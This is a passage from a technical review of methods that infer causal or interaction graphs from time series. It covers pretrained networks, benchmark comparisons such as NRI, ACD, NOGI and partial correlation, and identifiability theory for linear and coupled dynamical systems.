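Without further training, causal pretraining does worse than linear Granger causality on almost every set, and usually worse than the size rule too. All these figures are somewhat generous, because Stein and colleagues report each method's results at its best settings, which a user couldn't pick without the true graph.

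Stein and colleagues then trained the network further on Bavarian stations and their true graph. This improved its results on every eastern German set, and on half of them it beat the best method from the first round. The network still hadn't been trained on the eastern German graph, but Bavarian rivers are a much better guide to that graph than random equations.

The last column shows that the extra training may not require a known graph. In *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train their model, PTCD, on simulated systems with known graphs. They then adapt it to the Bavarian recordings without using the Bavarian graph, by training it to reconstruct each series from its inferred causes, as ACD does. Its average AUROC on eastern Germany was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for linear Granger causality.

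Simulation also gives PTCD experiments to train on. Ouyang and colleagues overwrite one moment of a simulated recording with a random value, let the effects spread according to the true rules, and train the network to find the stretch where this happened. Without this task, the average AUROC fell to 0.81, and the sets with a removed source were among those that lost most. However, part of PTCD's lead comes from adaptation rather than its design. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, the transformer version of causal pretraining averages 0.80, far above its scores in the table, presumably because they adapted it to Bavaria as well.

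Another option is to train a network to combine the outputs of several discovery methods, which *TCD-Arena* (2026) did using artificial data. On 500 groups of five river stations, a transformer trained this way had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.85 for causal pretraining alone.

### The training set as an assumption

The river results make sense if we treat the training set as an assumption about the world. Classical methods rely on explicit assumptions, for example that all effects are linear. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) shows that a pretrained network relies on the same kind of assumptions, but they are implicit in the choice of simulations.

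Their clearest case has two variables and no time order. Let X and N be independent, each with density $\exp(-x - e^{-x})$, and let X cause Y:

$$Y = -X + N$$

Multiplying the densities of X and N gives the joint density of X and Y, which can be rearranged into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = \underbrace{e^{-y}\,(1 + e^{-y})^{-2}}_{\text{density of } Y}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\exp(-2\tilde n - e^{-\tilde n})}_{\text{density of } \tilde N}, \qquad \tilde n = x - \log(1 + e^{-y})$$

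But the same data also arise if Y comes first and causes X through $X = \log(1 + e^{-Y}) + \tilde N$, with $\tilde N$ independent of Y, so no amount of data can distinguish the two systems.

Montagna and colleagues trained a CSIvA network that got the direction right because it was trained only on systems where X causes Y. A network trained only on the reverse system did equally well on data from that system. When they trained on equal numbers of both, the error rate was about 50%. The data fit both directions equally well, so the correct posterior is also 50% and the network hadn't failed. A perfect network trained on nine forward systems for every backward one would assign 90% probability to X causing Y, solely because of the training mix.

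Montagna and colleagues prove that such ambiguous cases make up a negligible share of a broad family of systems, in which noise is added to a function of the cause and a second function may then distort the result. A more common problem is a mismatch between training and test systems. When they trained networks on one kind of causal function (linear, nonlinear, or nonlinear with a further distortion) and tested them on the others, the networks did no better than chance, even though data of each kind contain enough information to find the causal direction. Training on a mix of these kinds reduced the error from about 50% to about 20% on linear and nonlinear systems. Mixing noise distributions also helped, but a training set can include only some of the infinitely many possible distributions.

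In time series, the order of events settles the direction of many edges, but a hidden confounder can still create what looks like an edge. A network trained only on systems without hidden confounders hasn't learned to account for them. *Arrow* (2026), a pretrained model for data without time order, lists handling hidden confounders among its most immediate extensions. Kougioulis and colleagues say that their models don't detect violated assumptions, and that when assumptions are violated, the output may reflect the training data instead of the system.

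*CausalArena* (2026) points out that a model may score well on a benchmark because it is good at finding causes, or only because the test systems resemble the ones it trained on. Comparing two pretrained models is especially hard when they trained on different simulations.

### Twelve spins and the number of links

Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, examined what networks do when the test systems stop resembling the training ones. The kinetic Ising model is a standard model of magnetism in which each of many small magnets, or spins, tends to align with the spins it is linked to. Their version follows the average state $m_i$ of each spin:

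$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = -m_i + \tanh\Big(\frac{J}{T}\sum_j A_{ij}\, m_j\Big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if spins i and j are linked, J is the strength of a link and T is the temperature. Twelve spins form 66 pairs, of which 25 are linked. A model that predicts no links therefore gets 41 of 66 pairs right, or 62.1%.

A general rule for finding the links does exist. Rearranging the equation gives

$$\frac{T}{J}\tanh^{-1}\Big(\frac{dm_i}{dt} + m_i\Big) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, m_j$$

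so with a precise and varied enough recording at a known temperature, ordinary regression could recover $A$ for any lattice. The question is whether networks trained on examples learn something like it.

Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including a transformer and a three-layer convolutional network called CNN-3, on 35,000 recordings at T = 1 from only 10 to 50 lattices. On new recordings from the same lattices, all five beat the score for predicting no links, and the transformer did best. On unseen lattices, networks trained on 10 lattices got only about 56% of pairs right, which is below that score.

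With so few lattices in training, a network can do well by recognising which one produced a recording and recalling its links. This doesn't help on a new lattice, which is very unlikely to match one from training because there are about $10^{18}$ ways to place 25 links. AVICI and causal pretraining draw new graphs throughout their training data, which makes memorising them far less useful. The result is therefore evidence against training on too few graphs, but not against simulated training in general.

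Training on more lattices improved accuracy on unseen ones, with CNN-3 rising from about 56% to 61%. CNN-3's accuracy also looked the most stable when the temperature changed, staying near 63% at low temperatures while the transformer's fell from 90% to 75%. But on familiar lattices, the average number of links CNN-3 predicted had dropped from 18 to 3 as the number of training lattices grew, and it stayed near 3 at every temperature tested.

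Together, the count and the accuracy show how many links a model found. Starting from the 41 pairs that an empty graph gets right, each correct link adds one and each false link takes one away. If a model predicts k links and h of them are correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{41 + 2h - k}{66}$$

Solving for h gives the last column of this table.

| | Accuracy | Links predicted | Correct links, out of 25 |
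|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, T = 1 | 90% | 23 | about 21 |
| Transformer, T = 0.05 | 75% | 21 | about 15 |
| CNN-3, T = 0.05 | 63% | 3 | about 2 |

Even after its accuracy falls, the transformer finds about seven times as many true links as CNN-3. CNN-3's accuracy barely changes because nearly all of its correct predictions are for pairs that have no link.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on CNN-3's improvement on unseen lattices. A model that places 18 links at random would score 55.5% on average, and one that places 3 at random would score 61.0%. These are almost exactly CNN-3's scores with 10 and 50 training lattices. Zhu and colleagues report its link counts only for familiar lattices, but if the counts are similar on unseen ones, the only transferable thing CNN-3 learned from the extra lattices was to predict fewer links.

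The imbalance between links and non-links is part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues used lattices with 33 links, for which predicting no links gives only 50% accuracy. On these lattices, several models kept predicting close to the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures, but their accuracy still fell.

A plausible number of links can also be in the wrong places. At T = 10 and above, the transformer still predicted about 18 links, which made its graphs about as dense as those in its training set. But its accuracy was below 62.1%, so by the formula more than half of those links were false. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at high temperatures, because the tanh term shrinks towards zero and every spin decays at the same rate, whatever it is linked to, so the recordings contain almost no evidence of the links.

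## How accurate are the recovered graphs on systems with known answers?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from researchers testing their own new methods on systems they chose. *Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods for Interacting Dynamical Systems with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) instead compares 13 methods on the same simulations. Five are neural: NRI, ACD, Wang and Pang's iSIDG and two other relatives of NRI. The other eight are older and simpler, and many come from genetics. One is partial correlation, which measures how closely two series move together after accounting for all the others. Another, XGBGRN, uses decision trees to predict each entity's rate of change from the states of the rest.

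The test graphs have 15 to 100 entities and imitate 11 kinds of real network, from brain wiring to food webs. Each graph drives two simulations. One is the familiar set of springs, with four numbers per particle. The other, called NetSims, has one number per entity and follows a linear equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sigma \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j - \sigma x_i, \qquad \sigma = 0.1$$

where $N_i$ is the set of entities with an edge into i. The equation comes from the Netsim brain-scan simulations on which Löwe and colleagues tested ACD, but this version has no noise or outside input, so it is a much cleaner problem. The table gives AUROC for six of the 11 kinds of graph, averaged over graph sizes.

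| Kind of graph | Springs: NRI | Springs: ACD | Linear: NRI | Linear: ACD | Linear: partial correlation | Linear: XGBGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gene coexpression | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gene regulation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Man-made reactions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Social | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
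| Food web | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On the linear data, partial correlation beat NRI and ACD on all 11 kinds of graph. The gap was widest on gene coexpression graphs, where partial correlation was nearly perfect and the two neural methods did no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that neural methods excel on multi-dimensional data and that classical ones are preferable when each entity has a single number. The second claim has good support, but the first doesn't, because they ran only neural methods on the springs. The other eight methods accept only one number per entity. The two simulations also differ in more than dimension, and NRI scored 0.998 on 15-entity brain graphs with the same one-dimensional dynamics. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues chose the neural methods' settings on springs and most of the simple methods'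 settings on the linear data, then kept them fixed.

### Scores that ignore direction

Partial correlation gives the edge from i to j and the edge from j to i the same score. This doesn't lower its accuracy on the gene-coexpression graphs, which are undirected. It should lower its accuracy on the man-made reaction networks, where every edge runs one way, but partial correlation scored 0.98 there as well.

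The 30-entity version of these networks has 30 edges, so 870 of the 900 entries in its adjacency matrix (the table of all ordered pairs, including each entity with itself) are non-edges. Suppose a method finds every connected pair but knows nothing about direction. Each true edge then outranks 840 non-edges and ties with the 30 reversed edges. A tie counts as half, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{30/2}{870} = 0.983$$

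Partial correlation scored 0.983, and the same calculation also matches its scores at the other three sizes to within 0.0001. Partial correlation therefore found the connected pairs almost perfectly but did not show which entity drives which. AUPRC would have revealed this with a score of about 0.5, because half of the top 60 pairs point the wrong way, but Wang and colleagues report only AUROC. TIGRESS, a method that repeatedly regresses each entity on the others, scored 0.9998 on the same graphs, so it must have got nearly all the directions right.

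### Size, density and noise

Neural methods lose accuracy as the system grows. When the number of entities rose from 15 to 100, NRI's average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 on springs and from 0.66 to 0.57 on the linear data, while partial correlation's fell only slightly, from 0.932 to 0.925. The larger systems had far more possible edges but the same number of training recordings.

Accuracy was generally higher on graphs with longer average shortest paths and lower where each entity had many neighbours. Sparse graphs tend to have long paths, so we can't tell from these correlations which property matters. In the linear system, density could plausibly reduce accuracy directly. Each entity in a 100-entity food web receives input from about 40 others, which makes all the signals grow exponentially. They soon become nearly proportional to one another, so the recordings contain little evidence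 about individual edges.

Noise did the most damage to the neural methods. Wang and colleagues added random errors to the linear recordings of the brain graphs, where NRI had done best. With 15 entities, errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 cut NRI's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.730, and errors of 0.06 cut it to 0.507. Partial correlation still scored 0.911 with errors of 0.10. This is probably because the signals change slowly, typically by less than 0.01 between recorded steps, so even the smallest errors are larger than the changes NRI has to predict. Correlation uses the much larger differences across the whole recording. dynGENIE3, a tree-based method that also models rates of change, fell from 0.91 to 0.48.

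### Gene expression

The benchmark includes one dataset from real cells, a cancer cell line that is changing cell type. All 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on it. NRI scored 0.52, ACD 0.51 and partial correlation 0.55.

These scores are hard to interpret because the trajectories and the true graph are both uncertain. The original data cover 3,133 cells measured at five times over seven days, with different cells each time. Wang and colleagues linked each cell to a likely successor at the next time point, then interpolated to get 22 steps. For the true graph, they took 103 undirected links among 36 genes from STRING, a database of known and suspected interactions. They suggest that unreliable links, too little data or the complexity of the cells may have caused the failure. The result gives no reason to trust any of these methods on such data, but the problem may not have been solvable.

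### NOGI: a graph inside a differential equation

Sun and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty lies in predicting from one recorded step to the next. In the gap between two recorded states, particle 1 can affect particle 3 by way of particle 2, as in ACD's test data. A model that jumps across the gap in a single update can reproduce this only with a false edge from 1 to 3. Their method, NOGI, instead learns the rate of change at each instant:

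$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = f_v\Big(x_j,\; \sum_i W_{ij}\, f_e(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

A numerical solver adds up these rates to predict the next recorded state. In the chain of particles, particle 1 can then influence particle 3 without a direct edge as the solver steps through the gap between recorded states.

The graph is the matrix W, with one non-negative number for each ordered pair. NOGI has no encoder and draws no samples. Training adjusts W and the two networks together to minimise

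$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big\lVert x^{t+\phi} - \hat x^{t+\phi} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs of successive recordings and $\phi$ is the gap between them. The penalty pushes weights towards zero, and after each update NOGI resets any negative weight to zero. The weights have no upper limit. Doubling all of them while halving the messages would leave every prediction unchanged, so only their relative sizes have a meaning.

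NOGI calculates how each weight should change using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards from the prediction error. The solution gives the error's sensitivity to the state at each earlier moment, and NOGI uses this to accumulate a gradient for every edge across the whole gap. The method avoids storing the solver's intermediate steps. On 100 particles, it used about 1.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for ordinary backpropagation.

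Sun and colleagues also removed features of NOGI one at a time. Replacing the solver with a single update left the AUPRC on 100 connected particles at 1.00 when every state was recorded, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.85 when only one state in 50 was kept. Continuous time therefore helps when recordings are sparse. Changes to the weights had a much larger effect. On the full recording, limiting them to between 0 and 1 reduced the AUPRC from 1.00 to 0.70, and sampling the graph with Gumbel-softmax, as NRI does, reduced it to 0.34. On these tests, most of NOGI's advantage comes from learning one fixed, unbounded set of weights.

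### What NOGI recovered

Sun and colleagues tested NOGI on springs, Kuramoto oscillators, FitzHugh–Nagumo neurons (a simplified model of firing nerve cells) and a model of gene regulation. They ran each system with 10 and with 100 entities, on random graphs and on scale-free graphs, where a few hubs have many of the connections. NOGI came first or joint first in 30 of the 32 comparisons, which covered 16 settings with two metrics each.

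The table gives AUROC and then AUPRC on the scale-free graphs with 100 entities. AIDD samples its graph and predicts step by step. NGM and SCOTCH work in continuous time. NGM stores the graph in the weights of a separate network for each entity, while SCOTCH infers a probability distribution over graphs.

| | Springs | Oscillators | Gene regulation | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.59 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.13 | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.03 |
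| AIDD | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.01 |
| NGM | 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.30 |
| SCOTCH | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.61 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.22 |
| NOGI | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.89 |

On the random graphs of this size, NOGI scored 1.00 on both metrics for all four systems.

In the oscillator column, mutual information scores higher than AIDD on AUROC (0.90 to 0.83) but much lower on AUPRC (0.13 to 0.59). The graph has only 99 true edges and about 9,700 non-edges, so an AUROC of 0.90 means that nearly a thousand non-edges rank above a true edge on average. Drawing only the top-ranked edges would give a far more accurate graph with AIDD, despite its lower AUROC.

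NOGI's two losses are both on the ten-neuron scale-free graph, where its AUROC was 0.79 against NGM's 0.98 and its AUPRC was 0.71 against 0.94. Its scores varied widely between its three runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.50, which is almost exactly what two perfect runs and one failure would produce. The data contain enough information to recover the graph. When Sun and colleagues froze the dynamics that NOGI had learned on a random graph of ten neurons and refitted only W, both scores rose to 1.00. The failure therefore comes from having to learn the graph and the dynamics at the same time.

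NOGI averaged an AUROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC of 0.90 on 27 of the 28 original Netsim simulations, which imitate brain scans of 5 to 50 regions. (The other one was left out because its graph differs between subjects.) Its lowest AUROC was 0.81 and its lowest AUPRC 0.57, and it beat SCOTCH on every simulation. In Löwe and colleagues' tests, ACD scored an AUROC of 0.688 on a 15-region Netsim dataset. NOGI's results are good, and the problem is harder and more realistic than the benchmark's linear equation, though the scans are still simulated.

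### Why scores for the same method disagree

*GraIP*, the benchmark that reran NRI in 2026, allows a second comparison. The three papers give quite different scores for NRI on springs:

| | *GraIP* | Wang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Pairs with a spring | 50% | 7% to 58% | about 10% |
| Graphs | a new one for each simulation | one per training run | one per training run |
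| Recordings | many of 50 steps | 8,000 of 49 steps for training | one of 10,000 steps |
| NRI's AUROC | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

All three results can be correct because the tasks differ. NRI's encoder learns from many systems with different graphs, and it loses that advantage when every recording comes from the same system. Sun and colleagues attribute NRI's low scores to this mismatch. The amount of data and the density of the graph also matter. NRI's usual uniform prior is right for *GraIP*'s graphs but badly wrong for a graph with springs on a tenth of the pairs.

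Charged particles allow a cleaner comparison across system sizes, because every pair interacts and so density can't vary. *GraIP* reports an AUROC of 0.91 for NRI with five particles and 0.80 with ten. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it was 0.72 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. Taken together, the results show AUROC falling as the number of particles grows, although the two sets come from different simulations.

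Papers also differ in how they treat self-pairs, the entries for an entity's influence on itself. Löwe and colleagues leave them out, while some earlier work counts them as true edges. Wang and colleagues' scores fit the calculation above only if self-pairs count as non-edges. In a graph with 15 entities and 15 edges, 15 of the 210 non-edges are then self-pairs. A method that ranked self-influence above everything else would lose seven points of AUROC, even if it ranked all the other pairs perfectly.

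One table in *GraIP* lists an accuracy of 91.6% and an AUROC of 0.734 for the I-MLE gradient estimator on ten particles, but these can't both describe the same edge scores. A true edge above the threshold always outranks a non-edge below it, so AUROC is at least the share of true edges above the threshold times the share of non-edges below it. When half the pairs have springs, an accuracy of 91.6% makes that product at least 0.83. The two figures must therefore come from different outputs or different ways of matching edge types to springs, although the paper attributes the low AUROC to sensitivity to the threshold.

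Papers differ even on whether NRI can run with 100 entities. Sun and colleagues have no results for it at that size because they found its encoder too computationally demanding. Wang and colleagues ran it on a 32-gigabyte graphics card, using batches of eight recordings.

### What simulated systems leave untested

In all three papers' simulations, the effects on an entity are a sum of separate effects from its neighbours, sometimes divided by the number of neighbours. NRI, ACD and NOGI all compute messages in pairs and add them up, so their structure suits the simulated equations. Real systems may not combine effects this way, and none of these tests includes a gene that responds only when two others are active together. Sun and colleagues also note that NOGI can't distinguish an edge that promotes activity from one that suppresses it, because it uses one message function and non-negative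 weights.

The simulations also usually record every variable that matters. When Sun and colleagues hid the particles' velocities and kept their positions, NOGI's AUPRC on springs fell to 0.05. Hiding whole entities had less predictable effects. With 30% of the particles hidden, NOGI still recovered every spring among the visible ones. With 10% of the neurons hidden, its AUPRC was 0.95 and 0.97 for two random choices of neurons and 0.05 for a third.

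A user with a new system also has to choose settings without knowing the graph. NOGI's penalty $\lambda$ can greatly affect accuracy. On 100 neurons, the AUPRC was 1.00 with the smallest value tested and 0.08 with the largest. Sun and colleagues suggest training several times with each value, keeping the top 4% of edges from each run, and choosing the value at which the runs agree most. This worked in all five of their tests, but in four of them 4% was also the edge probability used to generate the graph, which a user wouldn't know. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. With the largest penalty on springs, the runs agreed on 93% of their combined top edges, but the AUPRC was 0.25.

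Noise is the other open problem. *GraIP* reports a preliminary observation that recovery tends to hold up to a certain noise level and then fall almost to chance. NOGI copes well with noise on springs, where its AUPRC was still 0.84 when the noise had more than half the amplitude of the signal. On the 100 neurons, NOGI recovered the graph perfectly from clean recordings, but NOGI, AIDD and NGM all failed with noise of about 3% of the signal's amplitude.

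## When do trajectories determine the interaction graph at all?

Noise, hidden entities and small datasets explain some of the failures above. But a graph can be impossible to recover even from perfect recordings of every entity, because two different graphs can produce exactly the same motion. Take two entities whose states $x_1$ and $x_2$ follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

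The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A$ is the influence of entity $j$ on entity $i$. Each entity here moves towards the other at a speed equal to the gap between them, so if both start at 1, neither moves. Two entities with no coupling, for which $A$ contains only zeros, would also stay at 1, as would a pair in which only entity 1 influences entity 2. Any matrix with rows $(-a, a)$ and $(b, -b)$ fits the recording, and a longer or more precise recording wouldn't distinguish between these matrices.

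Even when the entities move, their trajectories may not determine the graph. Starting from (1, −1), both entities shrink towards zero as $e^{-2t}$, and two uncoupled entities that each decay at rate 2 would do the same. Starting from (1, 0), however, entity 1 falls and entity 2 rises, both towards 0.5, and no other matrix produces that path. The graph is identifiable if it is the only one in the allowed class that is consistent with ideal data, which for this system depends on the starting state.

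### Synchronised oscillators

The same problem arises when Kuramoto oscillators synchronise, because the pull between two oscillators vanishes once their phases agree. Gill and Li (2025), in *Identifying Network Structure of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, point out that oscillators with identical natural frequencies synchronise on any connected network. In the long run, all connected networks therefore look alike, apart from a constant phase shift. The networks can still differ in how they reach synchrony, so a recording may contain plenty of evidence about the graph, but only if it includes that early period.

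*Inferring topologies via driving-based generalized synchronization of two-layer networks* (2015) reviews earlier work reporting that synchrony within one part of a network can hide that part of the graph. The graph is easier to infer when entities have varied or chaotic dynamics, so the varied natural frequencies in Kipf and colleagues' simulations help in this respect.

Oscillators with different natural frequencies can also lock together at constant phase differences. Each oscillator then gives only one equation, in which its natural frequency plus the total pull on it equals the common frequency. Five oscillators therefore give five equations for 20 possible coupling strengths. *Network inference applicable to both synchronous and desynchronous systems from oscillatory signals* (2024) describes nearly phase-locked networks as still hard to infer and says the usual remedy is to disrupt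 the synchrony from outside.

### Two conditions for linear systems

Stanhope, Rubin and Swigon (2014) showed exactly when one complete, noise-free trajectory of $dx/dt = Ax$ determines $A$. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2026) restates their result as two theorems, one about the system and one about the initial state.

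An eigenvector of A is a direction along which the system only grows or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the rate. The matrix above has eigenvectors (1, 1), with rate 0, and (1, −1), with rate −2. The Jordan form splits any matrix into blocks, each with one eigenvalue and one independent eigenvector. By the theorem for this system, if two blocks have the same eigenvalue, no single trajectory determines A, regardless of the starting state.

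Two uncoupled entities that both decay at rate 2 have this defect. Starting from (3, 1), they keep $x_1 = 3x_2$ as they decay to zero. Entity 1 therefore satisfies both the true equation $dx_1/dt = -2x_1$ and the false equation $dx_1/dt = -x_1 - 3x_2$, which includes an influence from entity 2. Starting points with other ratios give other false equations, but there is always one, so a single trajectory can never rule out coupling between these two entities.

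By the theorem about the start, a trajectory determines A exactly when it does not begin in an invariant proper subspace. A proper subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin and doesn't fill the whole space. It is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. For the coupled pair, the lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 = -x_2$ are invariant, which is why the starts (1, 1) and (1, −1) failed to determine A. A trajectory confined to one of these lines contains no evidence about what A does elsewhere, so any matrix that agrees with A on that line fits equally well.

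Confinement leaves a mark on the recording, because some fixed weighted sum of the states is always zero:

$$w_1 x_1(t) + w_2 x_2(t) + \dots + w_n x_n(t) = 0$$

Adding any multiple of $w$ to any row of A then leaves the motion unchanged. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory*, use this to test a recording without knowing A. The trajectory determines A exactly when the matrix $\int x(t)\,x(t)^\top dt$ is invertible, which means that no such sum exists. (These results assume a continuous recording. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) extends them to separate samples.)

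### Sparse systems

If every entry of A is drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one A has no repeated eigenvalues and a random starting state lies outside every invariant proper subspace. People often claim on this basis that almost all linear systems are identifiable from one trajectory. Casolo and colleagues show that this claim fails for sparse systems, whose graphs people most want to infer.

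In these random systems, each entry of A is zero with probability p, independently of the others. If column j contains only zeros, entity j influences nothing, not even itself. Two such columns give A two Jordan blocks with eigenvalue zero, so no single trajectory can determine A.

Suppose entity 3 decays and drives entities 1 and 2, which influence nothing:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_3, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_3, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = -x_3$$

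The sums $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$ never change. From a start of (0, 1, 1) they equal 1 and 2, so twice the first sum minus the second is always zero, which gives $x_3 = x_2 - 2x_1$. The equation for entity 1 could therefore also be $dx_1/dt = x_2 - 2x_1$. Both versions fit the recording perfectly, but one has an edge from 3 to 1 and the other has an edge from 2 to 1.

A given column of n entries is all zeros with probability $p^n$. The probability of at least two such columns is

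$$1 - (1 - p^n)^n - n\,p^n(1 - p^n)^{n-1}$$

For ten entities, this probability is about 0.03 at p = 0.7, 0.29 at p = 0.8 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. It is only a lower bound on the probability of failure, because A can fail without any empty columns. For example, if three entities each influence only entity 4, the rest of the system depends on them only through one weighted sum.

Larger systems can be sparser before they fail. Casolo and colleagues prove that there is a sharp threshold at

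$$p = 1 - \frac{\ln n}{n}$$

As n grows, systems clearly above the threshold almost always have the defect, and systems clearly below it almost never do. At the threshold, a column has $\ln n$ non-zero entries on average, or about 2.3 for ten entities and 4.6 for a hundred. A published poplar gene network has 9,268 edges among 1,690 genes, or 5.5 per gene, compared with a threshold of 7.4 for a network of that size.

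These results depend heavily on the diagonal of A. If every entity decays at its own rate, no column is empty and the eigenvalues almost surely differ, however sparse the graph is. Gene products do break down, but a list of which genes regulate which omits this decay, so the poplar comparison may be too pessimistic. The problem returns if all entities decay at the same rate, because this shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount, so repeated eigenvalues stay repeated. The linear equation in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has this form, so a single recording of it can leave the graph undetermined. Their methods had many recordings of each graph.

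### What practical methods recover

A practical method might still find the right graph among those that fit, for instance because it is biased towards simple ones. Casolo and colleagues tested this with two methods: SINDy, which here fits a linear equation by regression and deletes small coefficients, and a linear neural ODE, fitted to the trajectory using a numerical solver and gradient descent. They kept only the fits that closely reproduced the recording, then counted the entries of A that were zero in the true matrix but not in the estimate, or the reverse. For both methods, the share of these mismatches grew as the systems became sparser.

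Some of that growth may come from the scoring, which counts any coefficient above 0.00001 as an edge. An estimate with tiny non-zero coefficients everywhere would be scored wrong at exactly the true zeros, and sparser systems have more of those. The more convincing evidence is that both methods made larger errors when the same systems started closer to an invariant subspace.

Such near misses are common in practice. If the coupled pair starts at (1.01, 0.99), its trajectory determines A in principle, but the only visible effect of the coupling is that each entity moves by 0.01. Casolo and colleagues give a general bound. Let A′ be a false matrix that agrees with A on the nearest invariant subspace, and let d be the distance from that subspace to a start of length 1. Then

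$$\lVert x_A(t) - x_{A'}(t) \rVert \le C(t)\,\lVert A - A' \rVert\, d$$

where $C(t)$ depends on the two systems and the elapsed time. Halving d halves the largest possible difference between the trajectories. Longer recordings generally reduced the neural ODE's errors, but not from the starts nearest to the subspace.

Large systems are especially prone to this. Qiu and colleagues found that almost every random dense system is identifiable from a random initial state, but that the margin by which it is identifiable shrinks towards zero as the number of entities grows. They conclude that most large random systems are unidentifiable in practice without further information.

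### Unknown couplings and uninformative data

So far the form of the equations has been known. Angulo, Moreno and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction*, study a broader class in which influences act in pairs:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + u_i(t)$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the coupling function, $a_{ij}$ is its strength and $u_i$ is a known outside input. They ask when the data can determine all the strengths, and when the data can determine at least the adjacency pattern, which records only which entities influence which.

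When the coupling functions are uncertain, the strengths can't be recovered because, as with NOGI's weights, a change in $f_{ij}$ can cancel a change in $a_{ij}$. Signs and an entity's influence on itself can be lost in the same way. For example, $-x_1 + x_2$ could mean that entity 1 decays while entity 2 drives it, or that a single coupling acts on the difference $x_2 - x_1$. Both readings contain an edge from 2 to 1, and the adjacency pattern can still be recovered despite this uncertainty if the data are informative enough.

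"Informative enough" has an exact meaning here. For each entity i, let $f_i$ be the vector of all the coupling functions that act on it. The condition, called persistent excitation, is that the matrix

$$M_i = \int f_i(x(t))\, f_i(x(t))^\top dt$$

is invertible. For linear couplings this is the test of Qiu and colleagues. If $M_i$ isn't invertible, some combination of the possible influences on entity i is zero throughout the recording.

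An adjacency pattern contains much less information than a full matrix of strengths, so one would expect it to need less informative data. Angulo and colleagues prove that in general it doesn't, even when the coupling functions are known exactly. The system of three entities shows why. The true row for entity 1 is (0, 0, 1), and the weighted sum that stays at zero has weights (2, −1, 1). Every row of the form

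$$(0, 0, 1) + c\,(2, -1, 1)$$

therefore fits the data. With c = 0, only entity 3 drives entity 1. With c = −1, only entity 2 does, and with any other non-zero c, both do. The uncertainty about strengths is also uncertainty about which edges exist.

One exception is when entity 1 stays at exactly zero and no other combination vanishes. Then only its influence on itself is uncertain, and the edges from the other entities are recoverable. But even a slight change in the coupling functions would break this condition, so we can't rely on it in a real system.

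Prior knowledge of the strengths helps far more. Angulo and colleagues consider two species whose numbers have settled to constant levels, so that a recording of any length amounts to one measurement. In a standard ecological model with known growth rates, the measurement gives one equation per species:

$$a_{i1}x_1 + a_{i2}x_2 = -r_i$$

One equation can't determine two arbitrary strengths. But if each strength must be −1, 0 or 1, and the levels are 1 and 3, the left side has a different value for each of the nine combinations, so the measurement determines both strengths. If both levels are 1, the pairs (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) all give zero, so a measurement of zero doesn't determine the strengths. Angulo and colleagues prove that a finite set of allowed strengths is generally enough when the coupling functions are known. Known bounds on the strengths can be enough to recover their signs.

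### Noise, new starts and interventions

Noise can make the interaction graph easier or harder to infer, depending on where it enters. Measurement errors can hide the small movements on which a near miss depends. Random forces on the entities can push the system out of an invariant subspace. If a random push moves entity 1 of the coupled pair from 1 to 1.2, a gap opens and both entities move to close it, whereas an uncoupled entity 2 would stay where it was. This is why systems with random forces often have stronger guarantees of identifiability.

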